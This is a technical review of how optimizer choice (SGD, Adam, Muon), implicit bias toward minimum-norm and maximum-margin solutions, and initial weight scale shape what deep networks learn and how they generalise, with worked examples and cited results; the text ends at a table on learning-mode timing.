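# How optimizer dynamics shape what deep networks learn, in supervised training and beyond it

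## What the generalisation puzzle is and which training setting theory studied

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks on examples. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in many small steps until the network's outputs match the examples well. Many settings of the weights usually fit the same examples, and they can behave quite differently on new data. Training dynamics is the path the weights take from their starting values to their final ones. Since the mid-2010s, a central question in deep learning theory has been how much this path, rather than the network's design or the data, determines what a network learns.

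### Networks, losses and update rules

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is an input such as a photograph and θ is the list of all the weights. The function passes x through a series of layers, most of which multiply by a matrix of weights and then apply a simple nonlinear operation. A classifier outputs a score for each class. The training loss L(θ) measures how badly the outputs match the correct answers, averaged over the training examples.

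The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a short step the other way lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the step's length. The gradient over a whole dataset is slow to compute, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples, which gives a noisy gradient g. After training, they measure the test error, the share of wrong answers on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error.

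An optimizer is the rule that turns g into a change of the weights. Three matter most here:

- SGD (stochastic gradient descent): θ ← θ − η g
- Adam: θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), separately for each weight
- Muon: W ← W − η UVᵀ, for each weight matrix W whose averaged gradient is M = UΣVᵀ

Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients, m̂, and another of their squares, v̂, both corrected for starting at zero. Each step is proportional to m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where ε only prevents division by zero. If one weight's gradient is steadily a hundred times another's, SGD moves the first weight a hundred times as far, while Adam moves the two about equally.

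Muon does something similar for whole matrices. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, the entries of Σ. Muon drops Σ, so every direction present in the averaged gradient gets a step of about the same size, even where the gradient was weak. *NorMuon* (2025) sets out the usual recipe, in which about five rounds of an approximate matrix iteration push the singular values towards one. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, reserves Muon for the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends a standard method such as AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the remaining weights. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, an article on speeding up that iteration, describes Muon as becoming the optimizer of choice for leading language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, because it needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given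 loss. Most of the theory of generalisation, however, concerns SGD.

### Random labels and the limits of capacity

Classical statistical learning theory explains generalisation through capacity, meaning how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary data. If capacity is small relative to the number of examples, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The choice of optimizer is then almost irrelevant, because the guarantee covers whichever function training returns.

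Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this explanation applies to deep networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image classifiers without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 training images, reached 100% training accuracy on both the real and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the real labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels, again with no retuning.

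The network, and therefore its capacity, was the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, but the gap was 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. Any bound that depends on capacity alone has to allow for the 90-point gap, so it is too loose to be useful for the true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that SGD did reach functions that fit pure noise. This rules out the argument that effective capacity is low because SGD only ever reaches a small part of what the network could express. The standard regularisers, the techniques that practitioners add to discourage overfitting, also explain little of the generalisation. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) together raised Inception's test accuracy by some three points, to 89.05%.

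The experiment shows that an explanation of generalisation has to include the data and how a network and its training procedure respond to them. It does not show that SGD is the reason the network with real labels generalised, because the optimizer was also the same in both runs. Zhang and colleagues suggested SGD as one possible explanation because, in linear models, it converges to a solution with small weights overall. They conceded that this does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others. Bayesian accounts instead attribute generalisation to the functions that a network's design favours before any training.

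Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that every candidate of this kind needs a separate premise about the data. Even if a training procedure tends to select smooth or small-weight functions from those that fit the data, it does not follow that such functions will predict well. Classical theory has a theorem linking the capacity of a class of functions to the generalisation gap, but they found no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. An argument that an optimizer helps generalisation therefore needs evidence both that the optimizer has this tendency and that the tendency suits the task.

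After 2016 many theorists tried to rescue uniform convergence by applying it only to the functions that SGD tends to find. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave two reasons to doubt this approach. When they trained a five-layer network on MNIST handwritten digits, its test error fell with the number of training examples m roughly as 1/m^0.43, while two leading bounds on the error grew roughly as m^0.68. They also constructed cases, including an overparametrised linear classifier, in which gradient descent provably generalises with error below some small ε but uniform convergence cannot guarantee an error below 1 − ε. This holds even if the bound covers only the low-error classifiers that gradient descent picks. The learned boundaries in these examples are simple overall but have microscopic irregularities, which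 keep the bound loose because it must hold for every function and every sample at once.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the proofs, because the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their proofs count against uniform convergence as a method of proof, but they are compatible with gradient descent having a helpful bias, since gradient descent does generalise in their examples.

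### Double descent

A different line of evidence comes from making models larger. The textbook expectation is that test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model gains capacity and then rising as the model begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer networks with a random, untrained first layer on 10,000 MNIST digits, using more and more features. Test error traced the U and peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough freedom to fit every example. At that point it had no predictive ability. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent.

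Every model to the right of the peak fits the training data perfectly, so training loss cannot explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger model can represent more functions that fit the data, and hence some smoother ones with smaller norm (a measure of the overall size of the coefficients). This helps only if the fitting procedure selects one of the smoother functions. In the random-feature model, they explicitly chose the solution with the smallest norm whenever several fitted. They saw a similar curve in two-layer networks with all weights trained, but they only conjectured that SGD makes an equivalent choice there.

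Double descent may have received more attention than its practical importance justifies. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the same curve in a linear model, so it is not unique to deep networks, and traces the phenomenon back about three decades before its rediscovery. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models, and suggest that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, may remove it. Belkin and colleagues themselves estimated that interpolating ImageNet could take around a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had, and thought the classical curve was the better guide in such cases. Exact theory exists for linear regression and a few related models, but according to the review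 *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete account for deep networks.

### The standard setting and current practice

Most of the theory about these results assumes the same training setting. The training set is a fixed, finite set of labelled examples drawn independently from a single distribution, and the test examples come from the same distribution. The network starts from random weights and has more weights than it needs. Training passes over the data many times, until the loss is at or near zero. The optimizer is SGD or an idealisation called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate shrinks to zero.

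Interpolation produces a large set of solutions with the same training loss, a fixed dataset keeps that set unchanged during training, and gradient flow gives a smooth path that mathematicians can sometimes solve for exactly. Together, these assumptions make the generalisation puzzle a precise question about which zero-loss solution the path reaches and why that solution predicts well.

Much of current practice differs from the setting that theory studied. The rows below overlap (language-model pretraining is self-supervised, and fine-tuning often uses reinforcement learning), and each lists the most important difference.

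| Setting | What the network trains on | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass pretraining | A long stream of text, each piece used about once | Many passes and interpolation: training ends without an exact fit |
| Self-supervised learning | Targets made from the inputs, such as a second crop of the same photograph | Labels from outside, and a loss whose minimum is the real goal |
| Diffusion | Images with added noise, which the network learns to remove | Harmless interpolation: an exact minimum on a finite set reproduces the training images |
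| Reinforcement learning | Actions or answers that the network itself produced, with rewards | A fixed dataset: each update changes the data that follow |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller set of demonstrations or rewards | A random start: the result depends on what pretraining left in the weights |

The choice of optimizer is another mismatch across the rows, since large language models train with Adam-like methods or Muon. The assumption that data are drawn independently from one distribution is also a mismatch. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, that this assumption fails to capture the mixtures of web text, books and code on which these models train.

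### Three ways in which dynamics can matter

"Training dynamics matter for generalisation" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

*Selection* means that the dynamics determine which of several solutions with equal loss training reaches. If the only training example requires 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 and both weights start at zero, SGD ends at (3, 1) and Adam at (2.5, 2.5). Both solutions fit the example equally well but give different predictions on almost every other input.

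*Timing* means that the dynamics determine what the network has learned when training stops. If training stops early, a classifier may have learned the broad differences between cats and dogs but not yet memorised the few mislabelled photographs.

*Feedback* means that the network's weights change the data or targets it later learns from. For example, a robot that comes to prefer the left corridor gathers little further experience of the right one.

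Different experiments can distinguish these routes. A difference between two optimizers is due to timing if it fades when both runs continue for longer, and it points to selection if it persists at equal loss on identical data. To isolate feedback, an experimenter can record the data from one run and train a second network on the recording, so that the second network has no influence over the data it sees. The settings in the table also differ in which routes are possible. Selection requires solutions with equal loss, which interpolation guarantees, but two pretrained models can also have equal loss well above zero. Timing has no such requirement, so it is the first explanation to consider in one-pass training. The standard setting excludes feedback by construction, so theorems about that setting do not cover it.

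### What a theory of training should predict

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a research programme that would cover far more than the choice among interpolating solutions. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of mechanics in physics. Such a theory should predict important statistics of the training process, the network's internal representations, its final weights and its performance. The predictions should be quantitative, follow from a first-principles description of training, and be falsifiable by simple experiments. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to the worst-case guarantees of classical theory, which is sensible given the bounds that turned out to be vacuous. They also want the theory to include its own limits, reduce trial and error in choosing learning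 rates and other settings, provide tools for designing datasets, and give work on AI safety firmer foundations.

They can point to successes. One is a way of scaling networks that lets developers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one. Another is a quantitative account of how sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss, behaves under full-batch gradient descent. For the newer settings, they cite evidence that language-model fine-tuning stays close to a regime where the network is approximately linear in its weights and existing mathematics works well.

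The theory still has wide gaps. The two main families of solvable models are each linear in either the data or the weights, and no general solvable model is nonlinear in both. Limits that take the number of weights to infinity with a fixed dataset allow perfect interpolation, so they miss the scaling laws, the regular decline of loss as models and datasets grow together. The first of the paper's ten open directions is to find solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning and to determine whether they could be usefully applied to self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning and diffusion. Others include explaining why Adam and Muon consistently outperform SGD in training large language models, and determining whether deep networks minimise some definite notion of complexity.

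## How the update rule picks one solution when many fit the data

SGD and Adam reached different exact fits in the two-weight example. A similar example with a third update rule shows what each rule minimises. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly.

### Three update rules, one example

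With the squared loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2). It shrinks as the fit improves but always lies along (1, 2). Starting at (0, 0) with small steps, three rules reach three different points:

- Gradient descent moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁, in proportion to the gradient, and reaches (1, 2).
- Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount, using only the sign of each gradient entry, and reaches (5/3, 5/3). This is an idealised Adam: without the running averages and ε, Adam's step m̂/√v̂ is just g/|g|.
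- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, here w₂, and reaches (0, 2.5).

| Update rule | End point | Euclidean norm | Largest entry | Sum of absolute values | Prediction for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

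Each of the three rules ends at the exact fit that is smallest in a particular norm. All three are forms of steepest descent, which considers every step of size one in a chosen norm and takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. With a single example, the best step never changes direction, so the path is a straight line. This line gains as much output as possible per unit of norm, so it reaches an exact fit at the smallest possible norm.

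### The minimum-norm theorem for gradient descent

For gradient descent, the result holds with any number of examples. Let the inputs be x₁, …, x_N, with fewer examples than weights. Each example contributes a multiple of its own input to the gradient, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of the inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Suppose training converges to an exact fit w, and let v be any other exact fit. Both give the same output on every training input, so (v − w) · xₙ = 0 for every n. The difference v − w is at right angles to every input, and therefore to w, which is a weighted sum of inputs. By Pythagoras,

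‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²,

so v has a larger norm than w. In the example, v = (5, 0) also fits, and 25 = 5 + 20.

The proof does not depend on the step size. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that minibatches and momentum also keep the weights in the span, so neither changes the end point when training starts at zero. From any other starting point, gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest to it.

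Sign descent leaves the span at its first step, since (1, 1) is not a multiple of (1, 2). The pattern in the table does not hold for all norms and datasets. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent under a norm between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean norm, on two examples with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and targets 1 and 10. The end point depended on the step size, and even infinitesimal steps did not lead to the fit with the smallest norm. With two examples, the errors shrink at different rates, so the gradient changes direction during training and the path curves.

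### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train with a loss that never reaches zero. For a label y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y(w · x) is positive when the answer is correct. If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Doubling that w lowers the loss further, so training makes the weights grow without limit. The class a linear classifier assigns depends only on the direction of w, so the solutions differ in the direction w/‖w‖ that training approaches.

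Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It is the direction of the vector ŵ that minimises ‖w‖² subject to yₙ(w · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n, the classical support vector machine. After t steps the weights are

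w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

Because the loss has an exponential tail, each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−z), where z is the example's margin. Suppose two examples have z = 1 and z = 2 when the weights have length 1. The example with the smaller margin contributes 2.7 times as much as the other. If the weights grow to ten times that length in the same direction, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the weights keep growing, the examples nearest the decision boundary eventually supply almost the whole gradient, and the weights become a weighted sum of those examples alone, which is the form of the maximum-margin solution.

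The same exponential makes convergence very slow. As the gradient shrinks, the length of the weight vector grows only like log t. The remainder stays bounded, so the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the error in direction.

The boundary keeps turning after training error reaches zero. Training error counts only misclassified examples, but the loss stays positive on every example, so the examples nearest the boundary continue to move it. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 long past this point. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, training error fell from 0.07% to 0% and error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The held-out loss meanwhile rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because growing weights make the remaining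 mistakes more confident. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have been too early, although the gain in accuracy was small and one run of a nonlinear network cannot show that a growing margin caused it.

### Other norms, Adam and Muon

Classification is easier to characterise than regression. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, with the exponential loss e^(−z), steepest descent under any norm maximises the margin measured in that norm, from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. The weights grow without limit, so the early steps become negligible, whereas in regression they permanently affect the solution. If the input (1, 2) in the worked example has the label +1 instead of a regression target, the three rules produce weights that point along (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). All three classify the training example correctly, but gradient descent assigns a new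 input (1, −0.6) to the negative class and sign descent assigns it to the positive one.

Methods that rescale each weight's step need separate proofs. AdaGrad divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that these sums stay finite on separable data, so early gradients never lose their influence and the final direction can depend on the start and the step size. Adam instead uses a running average in which old gradients fade, which makes it behave more like sign descent. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that, for any number of classes, sign descent and Adam without ε both maximise the margin relative to the largest entry of the weight matrix. The gap to the maximum margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) for sign descent and t^(−1/3) for Adam, much faster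 than the 1/log t of plain gradient descent.

They also covered spectral descent, which is Muon without momentum and with exact orthogonalisation, so every nonzero singular value of the gradient becomes one. It maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. If the two weights in the worked example are placed on the diagonal of a 2×2 matrix and the input is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, spectral descent gives both diagonal entries equal steps and ends with 5/3 in each, like sign descent.

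### What practical implementations change

Real implementations depart from these idealised rules, and several results from 2025 and 2026 show that small departures can change the limit.

Adam's ε can change which solution the optimizer picks. PyTorch sets it to 10⁻⁸ by default, which is negligible at first. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients become smaller than ε, the update becomes roughly g/ε, and Adam turns into gradient descent with a large learning rate. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long this takes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the default ε, before multiplying by a constant. At that point, the classifier still nearly maximises the largest-entry margin. Its weights have a length of about log(1/ε),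 so turning them takes a comparable amount of movement, and by then they barely move. Reaching a given Euclidean margin above what the largest-entry solutions offer therefore takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, where 1/ε is 100 million by default. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the number of steps is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

On ordinary timescales, the theory without ε seems to describe full-batch Adam better, even though the theory with ε gives the true limit. Which margin Adam has maximised therefore depends partly on how long it has been training. Fan and Szepesvári add that the late shift between margins can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on the data.

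Muon has a similar constant, about 10⁻⁷, and it only approximates the orthogonalisation. It divides the gradient by its overall size, then applies the polynomial 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ to each singular value, usually for five rounds. In the worked example, the division changes the singular values from 1 and 2 to 0.45 and 0.89, and the five rounds change them to about 1.11 and 0.69. Training ends near (2.24, 1.38), which is not the smallest fit in any of the norms above. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that without the constant, a fixed number of rounds can select a direction that maximises neither the spectral nor the Euclidean margin.

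Wu and colleagues proved that Muon ends up at the same limit as gradient descent when the constant is included. A very small gradient remains very small after Muon divides it by its size plus the constant, and the polynomial is almost a straight line near zero, so five rounds just multiply the gradient by 3.4445⁵, or about 485. However, for the logistic loss without momentum, with default settings and inputs of norm 1, the theorem requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹, far smaller than anyone would use. It corrects the idealised account of the limit, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training runs. Wu and colleagues also show that the spectral bias returns if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time.

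Minibatches are a larger departure, since nearly all training uses them. SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient, so the noise from small batches averages out. This doesn't hold for signs. If three examples have gradients of 1, 1 and −5 for some weight, the mean gradient is −1, but the mean of the signs is 1/3. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step. They constructed datasets in which all the entries of an input have the same absolute value, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Every weight then has the same gradient history apart from signs, so Adam rescales all the weights equally and training converges to the Euclidean maximum margin. Full-batch Adam on the same data converges to the largest-entry margin. On ten random Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam also moved away from the full-batch direction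 and ended closer to the Euclidean one.

Momentum can undo some of the harm that mini-batches do to normalised steepest descent, the family that includes sign descent and Muon's idealised update. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, showed that without momentum, these methods can fail even to classify separable training data when each epoch has more than one batch. With momentum, each method reaches nearly the maximum margin in its own norm, and the gap shrinks to zero as the batch size grows or the momentum parameter approaches one.

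All the results in the table below are for linear models on separable data.

| Method | Margin it maximises in the limit | Further conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | Small fixed learning rate | Soudry and colleagues |
| Adam, full batch, no ε | Largest entry | Decaying learning rate, no zero entries in the first gradient | Fan and colleagues |
| Adam, full batch, with ε | Euclidean, after a very long time | Decaying learning rate | Fan and Szepesvári |
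| Adam, one example per step, no ε | Euclidean on constructed data | Decaying learning rate, loss that reaches zero in the limit | Baek and colleagues |
| Spectral descent, exact | Spectral | Full batch, decaying learning rate | Fan and colleagues |
| Muon as implemented | Euclidean | Full batch, extremely small fixed learning rate | Wu and colleagues |
| Minibatch sign descent or Muon with momentum | Nearly the maximum in the method's own norm | Exact update rule, decaying learning rate, large batch or strong momentum | Li and colleagues |

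### From linear models to networks

Extensions to deep networks mostly concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. Plain L-layer networks without bias terms are homogeneous if they use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Residual connections, which are common in modern networks, generally break this property. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), Lyu and Li proved in 2019 that any direction the weights of a homogeneous network approach under gradient descent satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the Euclidean maximum-margin problem. Tsilivis and colleagues later generalised the result to steepest descent under other norms.

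Gronich and Vardi also analyse Adam without ε, which is biased towards maximising the margin relative to the largest absolute weight, and Muon with exact orthogonalisation, which is biased towards maximising it relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. They assume infinitesimal steps with a decaying learning rate, and weights whose direction converges to one that classifies every training example correctly. They also assume a smooth network, which rules out ReLU activations but allows squared ReLU.

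The conclusion is also weaker than in the linear case. The KKT conditions are first-order conditions, analogous to a zero derivative. In a deep network, a point can satisfy them without having the largest margin, even among its neighbours. The norm measures the weights, and many different weight settings compute the same function. Soudry and colleagues noted that it was unclear in general how a bias in the weights translates into a bias in the predictions.

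In matrix factorisation, a norm may be the wrong kind of description of the solution that training selects. The model, which is the simplest deep linear network, writes a matrix as a product W = UVᵀ, trains U and V by gradient descent on a few known entries of W, and then fills in the missing ones. Gunasekar and colleagues recount an earlier conjecture that training from very small weights, with very small steps, selects the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Later work proved the conjecture under an additional condition on the measurements.

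Razin and Cohen (2020) gave a 2×2 counterexample to the idea that gradient flow picks a solution with a small norm. Both off-diagonal entries should be 1 and the lower-right entry 0, while the upper-left entry a is unknown. Every exact fit has determinant a · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. But if the matrix is trained as a product UVᵀ whose factors start in balance (UᵀU = VᵀV), gradient flow cannot change the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1 as the loss falls to zero. Since the lower-right entry approaches 0, a must grow without bound. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, even though a = 0 would fit the data with a small norm. Training does reduce the effective rank, because one singular value increasingly dominates the other.

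### When the loss does not approach zero

All the margin theorems require a training loss that approaches zero. If no linear classifier fits all the labels, the logistic loss typically has a single finite minimum, given enough varied inputs. Every optimizer that converges then ends at the same classifier.

Language-model pretraining also stops well above zero loss. In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) studied a small model of this situation, in which a single layer learns a fixed teacher's labels from fresh examples at every step. The length and direction of the weights still evolved differently under different optimizers. The loss due to wrong direction fell with training time t as t^(−0.33) under SGD and only t^(−0.08) under Adam, while the loss due to weights that were too short fell faster under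 Adam. Yet when they tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the loss fell roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of examples under all seven optimizers. In this model, the optimizer changed the speed of learning and the power law's constant factor, but not its exponent.

### Which norm generalises best

As Sterkenburg and colleagues warned, whether the selected solution predicts well depends on the data. In the worked example, gradient descent's solution correctly predicts the output for the input (1, 0) if the true weights are (1, 2), and coordinate descent's solution does so if only the second input matters.

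*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a dataset on which adaptive methods fail badly. The first feature of every example equals its label, and the next two always equal 1. Each example also has features that no other example shares, one for a positive example and five for a negative one. With six positive and four negative training examples, sign descent gives the three common features equal positive weights and uses the unshared features to fit the training set exactly. A new example has none of the training examples' unshared features, so its score is proportional to its label plus 2, which is positive for both classes. On the same data, gradient descent finds the minimum-norm fit, which puts most of its weight on the first feature. It scores new positive examples at 0.93 and new negative ones at −0.58, so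 it classifies both correctly.

Wilson and colleagues also found that adaptive methods tended to generalise worse than SGD on real tasks, even when both reached a global minimum of the training loss, as Gunasekar and colleagues stress. For some years this made SGD the standard recommendation for image classifiers. The constructed example is sound, but later studies weakened the general claim. Loshchilov and Hutter traced part of Adam's disadvantage to the way its rescaling distorts weight decay, and introduced AdamW to correct this. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, tuned more of Adam's settings, including ε, and found that it then never did worse than SGD on the tasks they tried. A large ε turns Adam into SGD with momentum, so a tuned Adam may match SGD partly by behaving like it.

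Optimizers that reach the same test error can still select different functions. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tuned SGD, Adam and Muon separately for four kinds of network that forecast how much the share prices of large US companies will fluctuate. When they compared every combination of network and optimizer with every other, 59 of the 66 pairs had statistically indistinguishable test errors. They then trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches, changing only the optimizer. In eleven of twelve comparisons, forecasts from two different optimizers differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either one. Portfolios built on the forecasts had similar returns for their risk, but the amount of trading they required differed by up to 58%.

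## How the starting scale decides what is learned and in what order

The minimum-norm theorem covers models that are linear in their weights, which can be trained starting from zero weights. A plain deep network cannot, because its gradient is zero there, so practitioners start from random weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data almost without changing its internal features, while one that starts with small weights has to build features during training, and it builds some much sooner than others.

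### Lazy training as regression with fixed features

Near its starting weights θ₀, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. It lists how much the output for x would change with each weight. The right-hand side is a linear regression that uses this list as the features of x. The features can depend on x in complicated ways, but training does not alter them. Training is called lazy if the approximation holds until the end.

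For a network with one output, the squared loss ½Σ(f(xₙ) − yₙ)² and gradient flow, the prediction for any input x then changes as

df(x)/dt = −Σₙ K(x, xₙ) (f(xₙ) − yₙ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similar two inputs are under the network's starting weights. An error on a training example moves the prediction for x in proportion to the similarity between that example and x. Because K stays fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. By the minimum-norm theorem, training ends at the fit closest to θ₀. What the network learns easily therefore depends on its architecture and random starting weights, and is set before training uses any labels.

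Early work on this regime concerned extremely wide networks, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traced it to scale. If a network's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a larger factor α means the weights don't have to move as far to reach the targets. For example, the one-weight model f = α(w² − 1)x starts at w = 1 and has to output 3 for x = 1. With α = 1, the weight moves from 1 to 2 and the feature, 2αwx, doubles. With α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.015 and the feature changes by 1.5%. Chizat and colleagues proved that, in general, the distance the weights move and the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linear approximation both shrink like 1/α. In a homogeneous network with L layers, multiplying the starting weights by c has the same effect as multiplying α by c^L, so large starting weights also make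 training lazy if the initial output stays small.

### What moving features add

In rich training, the features change. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer student networks to imitate a small teacher network with three hidden neurons. The student's neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions when its starting weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. Both students fitted the training points almost exactly, so the starting scale selected which solution they learned. In a larger version with 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, test loss rose with the starting scale.

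Their results on photographs are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a wide VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training and 61.7% when a huge α made it lazy, while a wide ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. But the lazy networks also reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training images, because the linearised problem was so badly conditioned that gradient descent made little progress. Much of the gap may therefore come from a failure to fit the training data. Other methods with fixed features scored 82% to 84%, so fixed features alone do not explain the poor result. The theoretical evidence for the benefit of learning features is firmer. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks which learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods when the target has a suitable structure, such as depending on only a few directions in the input.

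The effect of width on laziness depends on how the network scales the sum of its neurons' contributions. Suppose N hidden neurons each shift their contribution by δ in a helpful direction. If the network divides their sum by √N, the output changes by √N · δ, so with 10,000 neurons a shift of 0.01 each is enough to change it by 1. If the network divides by N, each neuron has to shift by 1 to change the output by the same amount, however many neurons there are. Yang and Hu's maximal-update parametrisation (μP) extends division by N to deep networks by specifying how each layer's initial scale and learning rate should vary with width. Training then still changes the features as networks get wider. The best learning rate also stays almost constant across widths, so developers can reuse one tuned on a small model. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory is asymptotic and does not fully account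 for how well this reuse works at practical widths. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, but adds that this line of work does not address why overparametrised networks generalise.

### Strong patterns first

Rich training can be solved exactly in a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into independent modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.

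Suppose the starting weights line up with these modes. Each mode then has one effective weight in the first layer, p, and one in the second, q, and the network has learned the mode when pq = s. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq) and dq/dt = p(s − pq).

If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and their product a = pq follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so strong modes pull away from weak ones. Solving the equation shows that a mode reaches half its final strength at

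t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s,

where a₀ is the starting value. From a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 gets there at about t = 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at about t = 3.45.

| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 |

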